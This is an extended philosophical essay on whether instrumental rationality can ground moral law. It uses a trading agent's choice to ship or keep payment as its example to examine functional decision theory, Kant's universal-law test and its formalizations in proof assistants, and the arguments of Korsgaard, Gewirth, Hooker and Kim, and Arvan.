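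The theories disagree most clearly about what a seller should do once it has the money. If the buyer paid because it correctly predicted what the seller would do, the payment depended on the seller's procedure. Suppose buyers predict correctly with probability a. A policy of shipping then brings 1 + 2a on average and a policy of keeping the money brings 5 − 4a, so shipping is better if a is more than 2/3.

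| The seller's situation | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| It trades simultaneously with a copy of itself | Default | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| It has been paid by a buyer that accurately predicted its choice | Keep the money | Keep the money | Ship |
| It has been paid by a buyer that would have paid any seller | Keep the money | Keep the money | Keep the money |

A seller that follows evidential decision theory is not honest in the second case, because it already knows that it has been paid and its choice gives it no new evidence about the buyer. Under functional decision theory, it is also rational for the hitchhiker to pay. This conclusion doesn't depend on Gauthier's claim that acts inherit their rationality from dispositions, because the theory treats choosing the act and choosing the policy as a single choice.

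Critics find this hard to accept for the same reason they reject Gauthier's claim. The hitchhiker is already in town, he knows it, and the driver can't take him back. Supporters reply that agents who reason this way don't reach town. To apply the theory, an agent also has to work out what would be true if a fixed procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives, and there is no agreed method for reasoning about such impossibilities. The answer seems clear for exact copies, but it is far from clear how much one language model's choice depends on another's procedure when different companies trained them on much of the same text.

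### Whom the constraint leaves out

Suppose a small shop pays the seller by standing order. Its owner never reads the seller's code or checks its record, and would have paid any seller, so neither the seller's disposition nor its choice affects the payment. Gauthier's constrained maximizer would ship the goods because the shop has done its part. A seller with Danielson's reciprocal disposition would not ship, and would gain more by keeping the 5. Under functional decision theory, the seller should not ship either.

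The agent that revises its preferences treats the shop no better. MacIntosh notices that a preference for retaliating against every attacker is wasteful, because some would have attacked regardless. He therefore recommends wanting to retaliate only against those whom the threat could have deterred. Similarly, a seller would prefer to keep faith only with buyers whose payment depended on its being trustworthy, and would prefer to cheat a buyer who trusts everybody.

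Some people have no choice to make that the agent could influence. Gauthier tried to protect them with a further rule, adapted from John Locke, which forbids making others worse off except to avoid becoming worse off oneself. Uzan-Milofsky discusses his example of two people who fish the same river, one of whom dumps waste that harms the other's catch downstream. Gauthier says that the polluter must stop or pay compensation, because otherwise the two can't go on to cooperate on terms that both have reason to keep. But that gives the polluter a reason only if it wants the cooperation. She concludes that Gauthier built impartiality into his idea of a fully rational agent rather than deriving it from the agent's interests. An agent that calculates only its own gain would keep dumping if that saved it 10 and trade with its neighbour would bring only 4.

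## What makes a moral law self-imposed

Most of the arguments so far give the seller no reason to ship to the small shop that pays by standing order, because the shop would pay any seller. Kant held that an agent must keep its promises even when it gains nothing. In his view, the agent imposes moral requirements on itself rather than receiving them from an outside authority, but they don't depend on what it wants.

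### Acting from duty

Kant's prudent merchant, who charges a child the same price as anyone else, acts in accordance with duty, because he does what duty requires. But he does it for the sake of his business. To act *from* duty, he would have to charge the honest price because duty requires it.

The two are harder to tell apart when someone enjoys doing what he ought to do. Kant imagines a man who takes pleasure in helping others until grief extinguishes his sympathy. If he then helps people anyway, because he ought to, his action has moral worth for the first time. Kant thinks conduct that merely happens to match the moral law is "contingent and precarious", even if its motive, like sympathy, isn't bad, because that motive will sometimes lead to breaking the law. A seller that ships only because it cares about the buyer will keep the money without shipping once its concern falls below the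 two-thirds weight that makes shipping worthwhile.

The difference between the two motives corresponds to the difference between hypothetical imperatives, which depend on the agent's ends, and categorical ones, which don't. A command's wording doesn't always show which kind it is. "If you have accepted payment, deliver" contains an "if" but can still be categorical, because the condition is about what the seller has done, not what it wants. "Always deliver" on a warehouse wall is hypothetical if the owner only means that late parcels are bad for business.

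Kant adds that only agents that might do wrong need imperatives. A perfectly good will would do what is right without any "ought". But a seller doesn't have a perfectly good will just because its owner has removed every instruction that would let it keep a payment without shipping. Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its *idea* of a law. The restricted seller may ship parcels according to a law without acting on any idea of that law, as a falling object does.

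### Autonomy and heteronomy

Autonomy, in Kant's sense, is a will's capacity to be a law to itself. An autonomous agent acts on a principle because the principle is fit to be a law for everyone, and needs no further motive. A heteronomous agent takes its law from something outside its own reason, such as an object it desires or an authority it hopes to please. Kant regards moral theories based on happiness or God's commands as heteronomous.

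This sense of "autonomous" differs from ordinary usage in two ways. Someone who always does as he likes is heteronomous, because his desires determine what he does. And a trading program that buys and sells without supervision is independent, but that doesn't show that it is autonomous.

Kant holds that we lay the moral law on ourselves "and yet also as in itself necessary". We are subject to it without asking our self-love for permission, but it is still a consequence of our own will. This can seem incoherent, since whoever makes a law can usually repeal it. Arithmetic is roughly comparable, in that someone who works out for herself that 7 × 8 is 56 relies on no authority but can't decide that it is 57.

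### Four marks

For Kant, a self-imposed moral law has four features: it binds the agent regardless of what the agent wants, it applies to every agent in the same position, the agent gives it to itself, and recognizing the law can motivate the agent to act. The last three can be derived from the first, but only with additional assumptions.

Suppose the seller must deliver regardless of what it wants. Then its duty doesn't depend on its particular desires. Kant infers that the duty doesn't depend on anything else peculiar to the seller either, so it must hold for every rational agent in that position. He says that "You ought not to lie" holds for other rational beings as well as humans.

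Now suppose the command comes from the seller's owner. The seller needs a reason to obey, and if that reason is fear or hope of reward, the duty still depends on a want. The law must therefore come from the seller's own reason. Recognizing the duty must also be able to move the seller without any further desire, because otherwise the seller would ship only when it happened to have that desire. Kant calls this motive respect and describes it as a feeling that reason itself produces. Hume would deny that reason can produce such a feeling.

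The argument has at least two weak points. First, a rule can be unconditional without being universal. A trader might commit unconditionally to refunding double for every late parcel without thinking other traders must do the same. Second, someone who believes moral truths exist independently of any will can agree that they bind us whatever we want, while denying that we give them to ourselves. The marks describe the kind of law Kant has in mind, but they don't establish that any law has them.

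The table shows which of the marks each of the two earlier kinds of honesty has. An agent's "position" here includes its circumstances but not its wants. If it included wants, any prudent advice would hold for everyone in the same position.

| Mark | The prudent rule "Never pocket a deposit" | The constrained maximizer's disposition |
|---|---|---|
| It binds whatever the agent wants | No. It lapses when the seller expects no more deposits | In part. It holds against the gain from a theft, but the agent adopts it to gain more overall |
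| It holds for every agent in the same position | No. A seller that doesn't care about later rewards has no reason to keep it | No. An agent that wants nothing cooperation could bring has no reason to adopt it |
| The agent gives it to itself | It makes the rule, but the rule's authority comes from the rewards | It may choose the disposition, but the disposition's authority comes from the gains |
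| Recognizing it can move the agent | Only if the agent also wants the later rewards | Yes, once the agent has the disposition |

The constrained maximizer comes closer. When it ships to the buyer that is closing down, it acts exactly like a seller that follows a moral law. But if buyers became much worse at telling honest sellers from thieves, the constrained maximizer would have good reason to get rid of its disposition if it could, while the other seller would have the same reason to ship as before.

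### Running the universal-law test

An unconditional law can't tell agents to pursue some particular end, because it would then bind only those who had that end. Kant concludes that the law can require only that an agent's principle be fit to serve as a law. He therefore tells us to act only on a maxim that we could also will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts, and it usually covers what the agent means to do and why. Later Kantians have turned this into a step-by-step procedure, which, as the philosopher Elijah Millgram describes it, begins by identifying the maxim. For the seller, the steps are as follows:

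1. *State the plan.* "When a buyer pays in advance, I will keep the money and ship nothing, in order to gain 5 rather than 3."
2. *Turn it into a law.* "Every seller that receives an advance payment keeps it and ships nothing."
3. *Imagine a world in which this law holds.* Buyers know what sellers do, so they no longer pay in advance.
4. *Ask whether one could will the plan and the law together.* The plan needs a buyer that pays, but under the law there are no such buyers, so the seller can't will both.
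5. *Draw the conclusion.* The plan is impermissible. If the seller takes the money, it must ship.

With the usual payoffs, the seller would gain 1 in the imagined world instead of the 5 it had hoped for. But the test doesn't involve comparing that 1 with the 3 it would get from honest trade. Kant says the maxim is reprehensible, but not because of any disadvantage to the agent or to anyone else. The seller knows that if it steals today, buyers will still pay other sellers tomorrow.

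The chance of discovery is irrelevant too. In his later *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagines holding a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. He argues that if a law allowed everyone to deny deposits that nobody could prove, nobody would make deposits. On this argument, denying the deposit would be wrong even for someone with Glaucon's ring, who had no chance of being discovered.

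### Two ways to find a contradiction

A world without deposits does not obviously contain a contradiction. On the *logical* reading of the test, the universalized plan is inconceivable. If sellers always kept advance payments, there would be no advance payments, so nobody could keep one. On the *practical* reading, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends, the plan would defeat its own purpose. The seller wants money, but in the imagined world he could not get it by keeping advance payments. Kant's wording supports both readings. He says that under a universal law of lying there would "properly be no promises", because nobody would believe them.

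The readings differ over acts that don't depend on any convention. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, discusses a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. A world where all mothers did this would be horrible but is conceivable, so the logical reading doesn't rule it out. On the practical reading, the mother wants to be alive to enjoy her sleep, but in a world where all mothers killed noisy children, her own mother might have killed her in infancy. This gives the right verdict for a bizarre reason. The danger to the mother's own life if everyone did this is surely not what makes killing her children wrong.

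The practical reading also shows that much of the test is instrumental. Within the imagined world, the seller only has to work out whether keeping the payment would get it the money, which takes the same skill as choosing a courier. But instrumental rationality doesn't require the seller to consider that world at all. In the actual world, keeping the payment is an effective way to gain 5, and the fact that the plan would fail in the imagined world doesn't make it a worse means in this one.

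An agent sometimes has an instrumental reason to imagine everyone acting alike. A trader that knows it is dealing with its own copy can do this to predict what the copy will do. The agents that shared a lake could do it to learn how to protect their own future catch. But Kant's test applies even when the agent is certain that nobody else will follow its example.

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) explains the extra demand as a ban on making an exception of oneself. The imagined world differs from the real one only in that everyone acts on the plan. A seller that acts on the plan but can't will it for everybody is claiming a privilege. This is a good account of what Kant thinks is wrong with the thief. But a thief that is happy to be an exception has made no mistake about means, so philosophers who want to show that it is irrational need a further argument.

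### Plans that get the wrong verdict

Whether a plan passes depends on how the agent describes it, and an agent can describe its plan narrowly enough to pass. In Singh's example, a man plans to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. If everyone with that name did so, people would hardly trust one another any less, and his lies would still work. The seller could similarly plan to keep the payment for order number 48,213 and no other.

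Kantians can reply that the maxim must be the principle the agent really acts on. A human thief doesn't care about the order number. He steals because he wants the money and expects to get away with it, and he would have stolen from another order in the same circumstances. This reply works less well when the agent is a program. If its code contains the line "if the order number is 48,213, keep the payment", the number really is part of its principle, however arbitrary that is.

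A more troubling plan is to cheat only those buyers that would pay any seller no matter what it did, such as the small shop with its standing order. If every seller did this, these buyers would still pay, at least until they ran out of money. On the practical reading, the main reason to condemn the plan is therefore that the shop would eventually go bankrupt. The test easily condemns stealing from buyers in general, because they would react, but it gives a much weaker reason to condemn a plan that targets only buyers who can't react.

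Harmless plans can also fail. Suppose the seller sends its parcels at three in the morning, when the courier network is quiet, so that they arrive sooner. If every seller did this, the network would jam at that hour and the plan would defeat its own purpose. But nobody thinks the seller is doing wrong. The seller could avoid the problem by describing its plan as "send parcels at whatever hour is quietest", since sellers following this policy would spread their parcels over the night.

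Singh discusses a similar defence of Kant's test. Critics of Kant worry that a man's plan to marry a man in order to spend his life with him would fail the test, because reproduction would stop if all men did so. Kantians often answer that the real plan is to marry the person one loves, which everyone could do. That is a sensible description, but whoever chooses it has already decided that love is relevant and the partner's sex is not. The John Doe plan likewise fails once we decide that a name is irrelevant. In both cases, we make the moral judgment when we choose the description, before we apply the test.

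### Writing the test as logic

Researchers who want to build the test into machines have to say exactly what a maxim is and what counts as a contradiction. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered three ways such a machine might work. It could check only for consistency, deducing verdicts directly from facts. It could use non-monotonic commonsense reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, as when the seller concludes that it must ship and then learns that the buyer has cancelled. Or it could test for coherence, much as a person revises a body of beliefs to fit a new one. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers objected that the consistency check might forbid only obviously contradictory plans.

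Singh wrote the test into Isabelle, a program that helps people construct and check formal proofs. The implementation uses dyadic deontic logic, which can express that an act is obligatory in a given context. A user enters a maxim with three parts, "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". An agent wills the maxim if it does A wherever C holds. The maxim is effective if the agent achieves G when it wills the maxim and not otherwise. Singh added Kant's principle as an axiom that prohibits any maxim that would no longer be effective if everyone willed it.

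The first version of the axiom was inconsistent, so Singh had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Automatic searches then confirmed that the revised axiom neither contradicts the underlying logic nor already follows from it.

In Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, a maxim has only two parts, an act and a purpose. To universalize it, one replaces the particular agent with every agent that has the purpose, and other names in the act with "someone". For example, "Karli makes a false promise to Jan to get travel money" becomes "everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone". Under the logic's rules about willing, agents don't will both a thing and its opposite, they will whatever follows from what they will, and when they act on a maxim, they take the act to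 be a cause of the maxim's purpose. A maxim is permissible only if an agent can will both the maxim and its universal law without a contradiction.

The table lists the cases they worked through, with the main facts that each of them had to supply.

| Source | Plan | Facts supplied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Say something false so that someone believes it | If everyone tells a particular falsehood, nobody believes it | Prohibited |
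| Singh | Say something false as a joke | The same, but a joke doesn't need anyone to believe it | Permissible |
| Singh | Lie to a murderer at the door to protect his victim | People don't believe what they take to be a lie | Permissible |
| Olson | Promise falsely to repay a friend, to get travel money | People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones | Impermissible |
| Olson | Murder a rival candidate, to get a job and keep it | Someone else wants the job, and the plan fails if anyone murders the planner | Impermissible |
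| Olson | Never help anyone, to have leisure | Everyone wants leisure, and nobody survives without help | Impermissible |

Most people would want these verdicts, but some of the proofs are less impressive. Korsgaard argues that lying to the murderer is permissible because he conceals his purpose and is therefore a liar himself. Singh supplied assumptions to represent this argument, but explains in a comment on the proof that it doesn't use them. The plan came out as permissible because the given facts were too weak to support a prohibition, not because the program had followed Korsgaard's reasoning.

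Olson's proof about false promises has the opposite problem, because it assumes too strong a fact, that people believe promises only when nobody makes false ones. A single false promise anywhere then destroys all trust, so Karli's own false promise defeats her plan, and one can derive the contradiction without assuming that anyone else does the same. Unlike the proofs about murder and about never helping, this proof doesn't need the universal law, which was supposed to be the moral part of the test. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and proposes adding terms such as "most" and "few" to the logic.

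The helping case involves a different kind of contradiction. If everyone refused to help others, Karli would die as well as miss the leisure she wants, and Olson counts being alive as necessary for willing anything. Kantians call this a contradiction in the will. It supports a duty to help some people sometimes, whereas a plan that undermines its own purpose supports a strict duty never to act on it. But the argument applies only to agents that need help. It wouldn't apply to an artificial agent that could keep running without anyone's help, which is a problem for a law meant to hold for every rational being.

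Singh also compared the Isabelle version with two alternatives on eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, such as whether obligations can ever contradict one another. Singh's version passed all eight, an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the underlying logic alone passed none. Singh had checked the system against these tests while building it, so the perfect score mostly shows that the system does what Singh intended. Olson worked out the proofs on paper and doesn't report a program that carries them out.

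### Who describes the plan

In both systems, a person supplies the description of the plan and the background facts. Singh envisages an "ethics engine" with a separate component that would turn real situations into maxims. Before the engine could judge a drone's plan to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital, this component would have to state the drone's circumstances, its act and its purpose of ending the war sooner. The hospital can affect the verdict only if the component mentions it. Olson concedes that Karli's plan to murder her rival might pass if we described it, truthfully, as destroying "a collection of cells". Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim, which prevents the John Doe trick but doesn't stop someone from redescribing the act in this way.

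Sanwoolu (2025) thinks language models could provide the descriptions. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued that Kant's test doesn't tell us which facts belong in a maxim. Causing someone pain is wrong, for example, but perhaps not if it is a lawful punishment, and then wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. Sanwoolu replies that people use practical judgment to pick out the relevant facts, and that transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a functional equivalent. They can use context to tell the "lies" in "Speak no lies" from the "lies" in "He lies down". But recognizing the sense of a word is much easier than recognizing that a conviction was unjust, and a model's success at the first is poor evidence that it can do the second.

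To illustrate the idea, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini to apply the categorical imperative to Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini answered that his maxim couldn't be universal because everyone would run out of resources, so baking the bread was unethical. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini suggested that Harry might be using the oven because he couldn't afford a better one, and that this maxim might pass or fail depending on how it was framed. It would probably pass, Gemini said, if he was using the oven only once while working towards something more sustainable.

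Sanwoolu concedes that Gemini reasoned about consequences, whereas a Kantian would have asked what Harry could will, but regards its mention of poverty as a sign that it is sensitive to relevant facts. The exchange also supports a less hopeful conclusion, since Gemini's answers treated taking the same loaf as forbidden under one description and probably permissible under another, and gave no grounds for choosing between the descriptions.

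Sanwoolu proposes training machines to infer a Kantian agent's values by observing its behavior. But Kant's merchant might charge everyone the same price from duty or for profit, and a machine couldn't infer which from his prices. It would also need to learn from his reasons, and would have to rely on him to report them honestly.

Sanwoolu doesn't claim that any of this would make a machine a moral agent. Sanwoolu considers machines heteronomous, because their law comes from their programming, and wants them to be "morally constrained" rather than held morally accountable. A machine can still follow a moral law it didn't give itself, just as a child can tell the truth because a parent insists on it. McDonald's *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022) discusses a bolder proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, who hope to give machines moral intelligence by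 programming them with principles of universalization and autonomy.

This is a reasonable aim for a designer, whether or not a law that someone else wrote could ever become the machine's own. The seller would act in accordance with duty without acting from it. But its good conduct would then depend on how it described its actions. If it described keeping the shop's payment as "holding funds that nobody has asked for", it could apply the test correctly and still ship nothing.

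## Arguments that instrumental reason leads to moral law

Someone who recognizes only instrumental reasons may doubt that reason issues any commands of the kind Kant describes. Several philosophers have tried to persuade this doubter by starting from something he already accepts, that an agent should take suitable means to its ends. There is a simple argument that they can't succeed:

1. Instrumental rationality only tells an agent what to do given its ends.
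2. Premises that depend on an agent's ends support only conclusions that depend on its ends.
3. A moral law holds whatever the agent's ends are.
4. Instrumental rationality therefore can't establish a moral law.

If the seller ships only to win another order, it no longer has a reason to ship once it stops wanting that order. Wanting a good reputation or fearing fines could give it another reason, but that reason would also depend on what it wants.

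The claim about conditional premises has an exception. If the seller can't do anything without electricity, it needs electricity whether it wants money, fame or honest trade, so "secure a supply of electricity" holds for any of these ends. AI researchers similarly predict that agents with very different final ends would all try to acquire resources and stay switched on. But this gives each agent a reason to secure only its own electricity, and a moral law would also have to protect the buyer's money.

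One can also give up the idea that morality holds whatever one's ends are. Gauthier comes close to this, since his constrained maximizer has reason to be fair only to those whose cooperation it wants. The arguments below try to keep the idea, and each has to deny one of the premises or add something to instrumental rationality.

### Korsgaard on means and required ends

The requirement to take the means to one's ends seems to bind every agent, whatever it wants. Mark Schroeder notes that on Thomas Hill's reading of Kant, this requirement has authority over all rational agents, just as the categorical imperative does. Some philosophers conclude that anyone who accepts the requirement has already accepted one command of pure reason and has no principled reason to refuse others.

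This argument is too quick because, although the requirement applies to everyone, what an agent must do to meet it still depends on the agent's ends. A thief, for example, must find an untraceable account. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay doubts that there is any such requirement. He argues that it would have to be one that agents can reasonably be expected to comply with and that they can also violate. On his view, some interpretations of the requirement meet the first condition and others meet the second, but none meets both.

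Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, an essay first published in 1997, offers a more ambitious argument. She denies that instrumental rationality could be the only practical requirement there is. Applied to the incoherent seller that intends to win another order but won't take the necessary step of shipping, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the seller's end is simply whatever it is most inclined to pursue at the moment, its failure to ship only shows that it no longer has the end. Nobody could then ever violate the means-end requirement.
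2. Willing an end must therefore be more than wanting it. The seller commits itself to bringing the end about, and regards this commitment as binding even when its desire weakens.
3. It can regard the commitment as binding only if it thinks there is a reason to pursue the end.
4. There is therefore no requirement to take the means to our ends unless there are also norms that tell us which ends to have.
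5. The authority of both kinds of norm comes from the agent's capacity to give laws to itself, which is the autonomy that Kant associates with the moral law.

The first two steps identify a real problem. If we infer an agent's ends directly from its behaviour, we can never find that it has failed to pursue them. But an intention can outlast a desire without the agent thinking that the end is worth pursuing. The seller's program could store the plan to win another order, schedule its other work around that plan, and flag any failure to carry it out as an error, all without a view about whether winning orders is good.

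On the wide-scope reading, the seller's fault resembles that of a traveller who believes that her only train leaves at six and also that it leaves at seven. We can criticize the seller without assuming there is any end it ought to have, just as we can criticize the traveller without telling her which belief to keep.

In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) objects that people often choose ends they don't endorse. Many of us are very good at putting off tasks we regard as worthwhile. A teacher may skip class to go to the beach on the first warm day of term without accepting that the pleasures of the beach are any reason to do so. Someone who is angry or bitter may even choose an action because it seems bad. All of these people can choose their means cleverly, so skill in pursuing an end doesn't show that the agent endorses it.

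Korsgaard replies that choosing must involve accepting a general law, because otherwise we couldn't distinguish an agent's choice from a psychological force that moves its body. Wallace grants that *reasons* are general. If being in the mood for an action film gives me a reason to see one tonight, then, other things being equal, it will give me the same reason on another night. But this generality is very modest and doesn't require me to consider whether everyone could act as I do.

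G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso raises a further difficulty for Korsgaard's account. The Mafioso has resolved to kill someone and holds himself to that resolution. According to *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (Kong, 2012), Korsgaard's account implies that he must will his maxim as a universal law and would therefore have to abandon his plan. But he could regard his resolution as binding simply because it is his own, or because his gang's code demands it. Even if every agent needs some norm for choosing its ends, that norm might be to act prudently or to serve its family, so Korsgaard still has to show that it must be moral.

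Kong also argues that Korsgaard misreads Kant. Kant calls hypothetical imperatives analytic because the idea of willing an end contains the idea of willing the necessary means. He calls the categorical imperative synthetic because we can't derive it from the idea of willing an end. Kong thinks this contrast makes no sense if both kinds of imperative get their authority from self-legislation. She holds that hypothetical imperatives rest on standards of knowledge and effectiveness, and that we can use moral reason to criticize instrumental choices because it is separate from them.

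*Do Hypothetical Imperatives Require Categorical Imperatives?* (2010) likewise rejects the idea that every hypothetical imperative depends on a categorical one, both as a reading of Kant and as a philosophical claim. Kant's remark that hypothetical imperatives need no special discussion seems to support these critics. Korsgaard could be right about instrumental reason even if she is wrong about Kant, but she would then need a better reason to think that a coherent thief is impossible.

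### Gewirth: from what an agent needs to what it may claim

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), makes use of the exception to the claim about conditional premises. He starts from goods that an agent needs whatever its ends are, namely freedom and well-being. He concludes that every agent must accept what he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency, which tells it to respect other agents' rights to these goods as well as its own. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, sets out the main steps of the argument. For the seller, they are as follows:

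1. I act for a purpose, such as gaining 5.
2. By my own standards, that purpose is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, which others ought to respect.
6. Other agents can argue in the same way, so every agent has this right.

If the argument succeeds, the seller contradicts itself when it deprives the buyer of something the buyer needs in order to act. (Whether one stolen payment does this would depend on how much the buyer has left.)

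The first four steps are fairly modest if "good" means "good by the agent's own standards". The controversial step is from needing something to having a right to it. The philosopher Jan Narveson objected that an agent only needs others to interfere little enough, and doesn't need a *right* to this. The seller can want everyone to leave its servers alone, and pay for good locks, without believing that a burglar has any reason to stay away.

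Suppose the seller stops at the fourth step and generalizes from there. Because it needs its own freedom for its own purposes, it accepts the following principle:

For every agent x, x has reason to protect x's own freedom.

This is perfectly universal. The seller accepts that the buyer has as much reason to guard its money as the seller has to guard its servers. But a moral law requires something else:

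For all agents x and y, x has reason to respect y's freedom.

The second principle doesn't follow from the first. When two traders bid for the last container of goods at an auction, each can accept that the other has good reason to try to win without having any reason to let the other win.

A defender of Gewirth could answer that an agent that doesn't claim a right to its freedom must accept that others may take it away, and that no agent can accept this about something it needs. But "accept" can mean either believing that something is true or putting up with it. The seller can believe that a burglar has no reason to leave its servers alone and still do all it can to prevent the burglary.

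Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, checked the argument with Isabelle, the proof assistant that Singh used for Kant's test. Their aim was to demonstrate a method, and they say explicitly that they aren't defending Gewirth's theory. A standard laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. To make the argument valid, however, they had to add premises that Gewirth hadn't stated:

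- If something is necessarily good from an agent's own perspective, it ought to be the case, provided that it is possible.
- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. This is stronger than the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can".
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not actually possible.

With these premises, the proof goes from "my freedom is necessarily good for me" to "I ought to have my freedom", to "my freedom ought to be possible", and to "nobody ought to interfere with it". In the proof, having a right to something means that nobody ought to interfere with it, so the seller has a right to its freedom.

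The argument's moral conclusion depends mostly on the first added premise. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the resulting obligation instrumental, but an ordinary instrumental "ought" would require only the seller to protect its freedom. Their logic doesn't tie the "ought" to a particular agent, so they can turn it into a demand on everyone else. Anyone who rejected the step from needs to rights will reject this premise for the same reason. The premise about interference oddly implies that if lightning destroys the seller's servers and makes its freedom impossible, somebody must have interfered.

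The formal proof is still useful because it shows exactly which claims a critic has to deny. It is also relevant to Kornai's hope that a verified version of Gewirth's argument could protect people from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Kornai wants to bind AGIs to ethical principles "the same way" that mathematics prevents even the cleverest AGI from squaring the circle with ruler and compass. Kornai claims that an error-free version of the argument would override the orthogonality thesis for any AGI able to understand it.

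But Gewirth's argument, if it is sound, shows only that an agent can't violate people's rights without contradicting itself, whereas the theorem about the circle rules out certain drawings whatever the person with the compass believes. Kornai concedes that the pain of contradiction is relatively mild and that people live with contradictions all the time. He also worries that an AGI might not recognize human beings as agents whose purposes count. In Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's formal version, anything that is an agent from its own perspective is an agent from every other perspective too, but this doesn't give a machine a way to identify the agents around it.

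Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) continue the project in *Safety without alignment*. They warn that an AGI's alignment with human values may fade as it evolves, and propose to base safety on Gewirth's kind of ethics instead, using theorem provers in an isolated computing environment. This plan would be attractive if rationality led to morality, since making a machine more rational would also make it safer. But that depends on the step from needs to rights, and a more rational machine will be better at noticing if that step fails.

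### Hooker and Kim: whether a thief can act at all

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, add a premise about reasons. They complain that AI researchers usually confuse autonomy with independence from human control. In their sense, a machine acts autonomously only if we can explain its behaviour in two ways, by its circuitry and by the reasons it had. A mosquito that bites someone doesn't act, because only biology and chemistry explain the bite. A hiccup isn't an action either, although holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is. Their main argument has four steps:

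1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. An agent's reasons can explain its behaviour only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Autonomous actions therefore can't be unethical.

Hooker and Kim defend the third step by appealing to the universality of reason. If I think certain reasons justify my action, I must think they justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply. They infer that someone who lies because it is convenient decides that everyone should lie when it is convenient. This leads them to a version of the universal-law test, and they conclude that a liar both adopts and rejects the same policy.

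They also derive a principle of respecting autonomy, which would help the small shop with its standing order. An agent acts on what they call an action plan, a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". The shop's plan is to pay when it needs stock, in order to receive the stock. Under the principle, it is unethical to choose an action plan that one must rationally believe will interfere with another agent's plan. A seller that keeps the shop's money interferes with the shop's plan, even if the shop would never notice or stop paying.

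Their argument for this principle is that if I violate your autonomy for certain reasons, you could conceivably have the same reasons to violate mine. Because reasons are universal, I am then endorsing the violation of my own autonomy, which means I am deciding not to do what I decide to do.

The example of the two bidders at the auction also weakens this argument. Each can say, "Winning serves my ends, so I have reason to outbid you, and you have the same kind of reason to outbid me," without deciding to lose. Similarly, a thieving seller can admit that another agent in its position would have just as much reason to steal from *it*, without adopting a policy of letting others steal. Universality of reason requires only that we judge like cases alike. Hooker and Kim need the stronger claim that whoever acts for a reason also decides on behalf of everyone who has that reason, and an instrumentally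 rational agent has no obvious need to accept it.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hooker (2018) makes a similar argument about happiness. If I value happiness for its own sake, he says, I can't hold that only *my* happiness is valuable, so I must value everyone's. This works against someone who believes that happiness is valuable wherever it occurs. But a seller whose final end is to have as much money as possible for itself need not believe that money is valuable when others hold it. The same difficulty arises for Nagel's argument that reasons shouldn't depend on who one is.

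Hooker and Kim's conclusion also has the strange consequence that a carefully planned fraud is no more an action than a hiccup is. Suppose the seller takes the money because it wants 5 and has calculated that nobody will find out. Hooker and Kim must deny that the seller acted at all, even though its reasons explain the theft very well and would help us to predict the next one. They themselves say that an agent's reasons need not be good or convincing, as long as they are coherent enough to explain what it did.

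Hooker's earlier version suggests a more natural test. In the example, a household robot neglects the dishes and explains that water would worsen the rust its mechanic recently found in its joints. Hooker says that if the owner can routinely talk to the robot in this way, the owner can rationally regard it as an agent. A dishonest seller could easily pass this test, as long as it was honest about its reasons for stealing.

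If we reserve the word "autonomous" for agents whose conduct is ethical, autonomous machines are ethical by definition, but engineers still have to build one. Hooker and Kim admit that a machine could be independent without being autonomous, and could ignore any code of ethics its makers had programmed into it. They present their work as a better concept of autonomy and don't claim to offer an engineering solution.

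Hooker and Kim give practical advice about checking a machine's reasons. Suppose the designer of a self-driving ambulance lets it use its siren for non-emergency trips, but writes a separate rule for each route and hour. Each rule applies so rarely that drivers would still make way if every ambulance followed it. Hooker and Kim insist on testing the general reason behind the rules, which is that the siren saves time. If ambulances used their sirens whenever this saved time, drivers would soon ignore them. This is a sensible way to catch a designer who has split a bad policy into harmless-looking pieces, even if the bad policy isn't a contradiction.

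### Arvan's bargain with future selves

In *Rightness as Fairness* (2016), Marcus Arvan tries to derive morality from an agent's non-moral interests. He thinks a theory should start only from what nearly everyone accepts, and that for practical reason this is means-end rationality alone. He then points out that most people want to avoid choices they will later regret.

Richard Dees, who reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, sets out the argument and its problems. For a person who is tempted to cheat, the main steps are as follows:

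1. I don't know what I will care about in the future. I may come to regret cheating, or I may not.
2. In some cases, I want more than a good bet about this. I want to know my future interests before I act.
3. Nobody can know them in advance, and calculating probabilities won't give me the certainty I want.
4. I can solve the problem by acting only in ways that my present self and every possible future self could agree on.
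5. Some of my possible future selves will care about other people, animals or even alien races. An agreement among all of them must therefore take everyone's interests into account.
6. The selves would agree to principles against coercion and in favour of helping others, with fair negotiation when these conflict.

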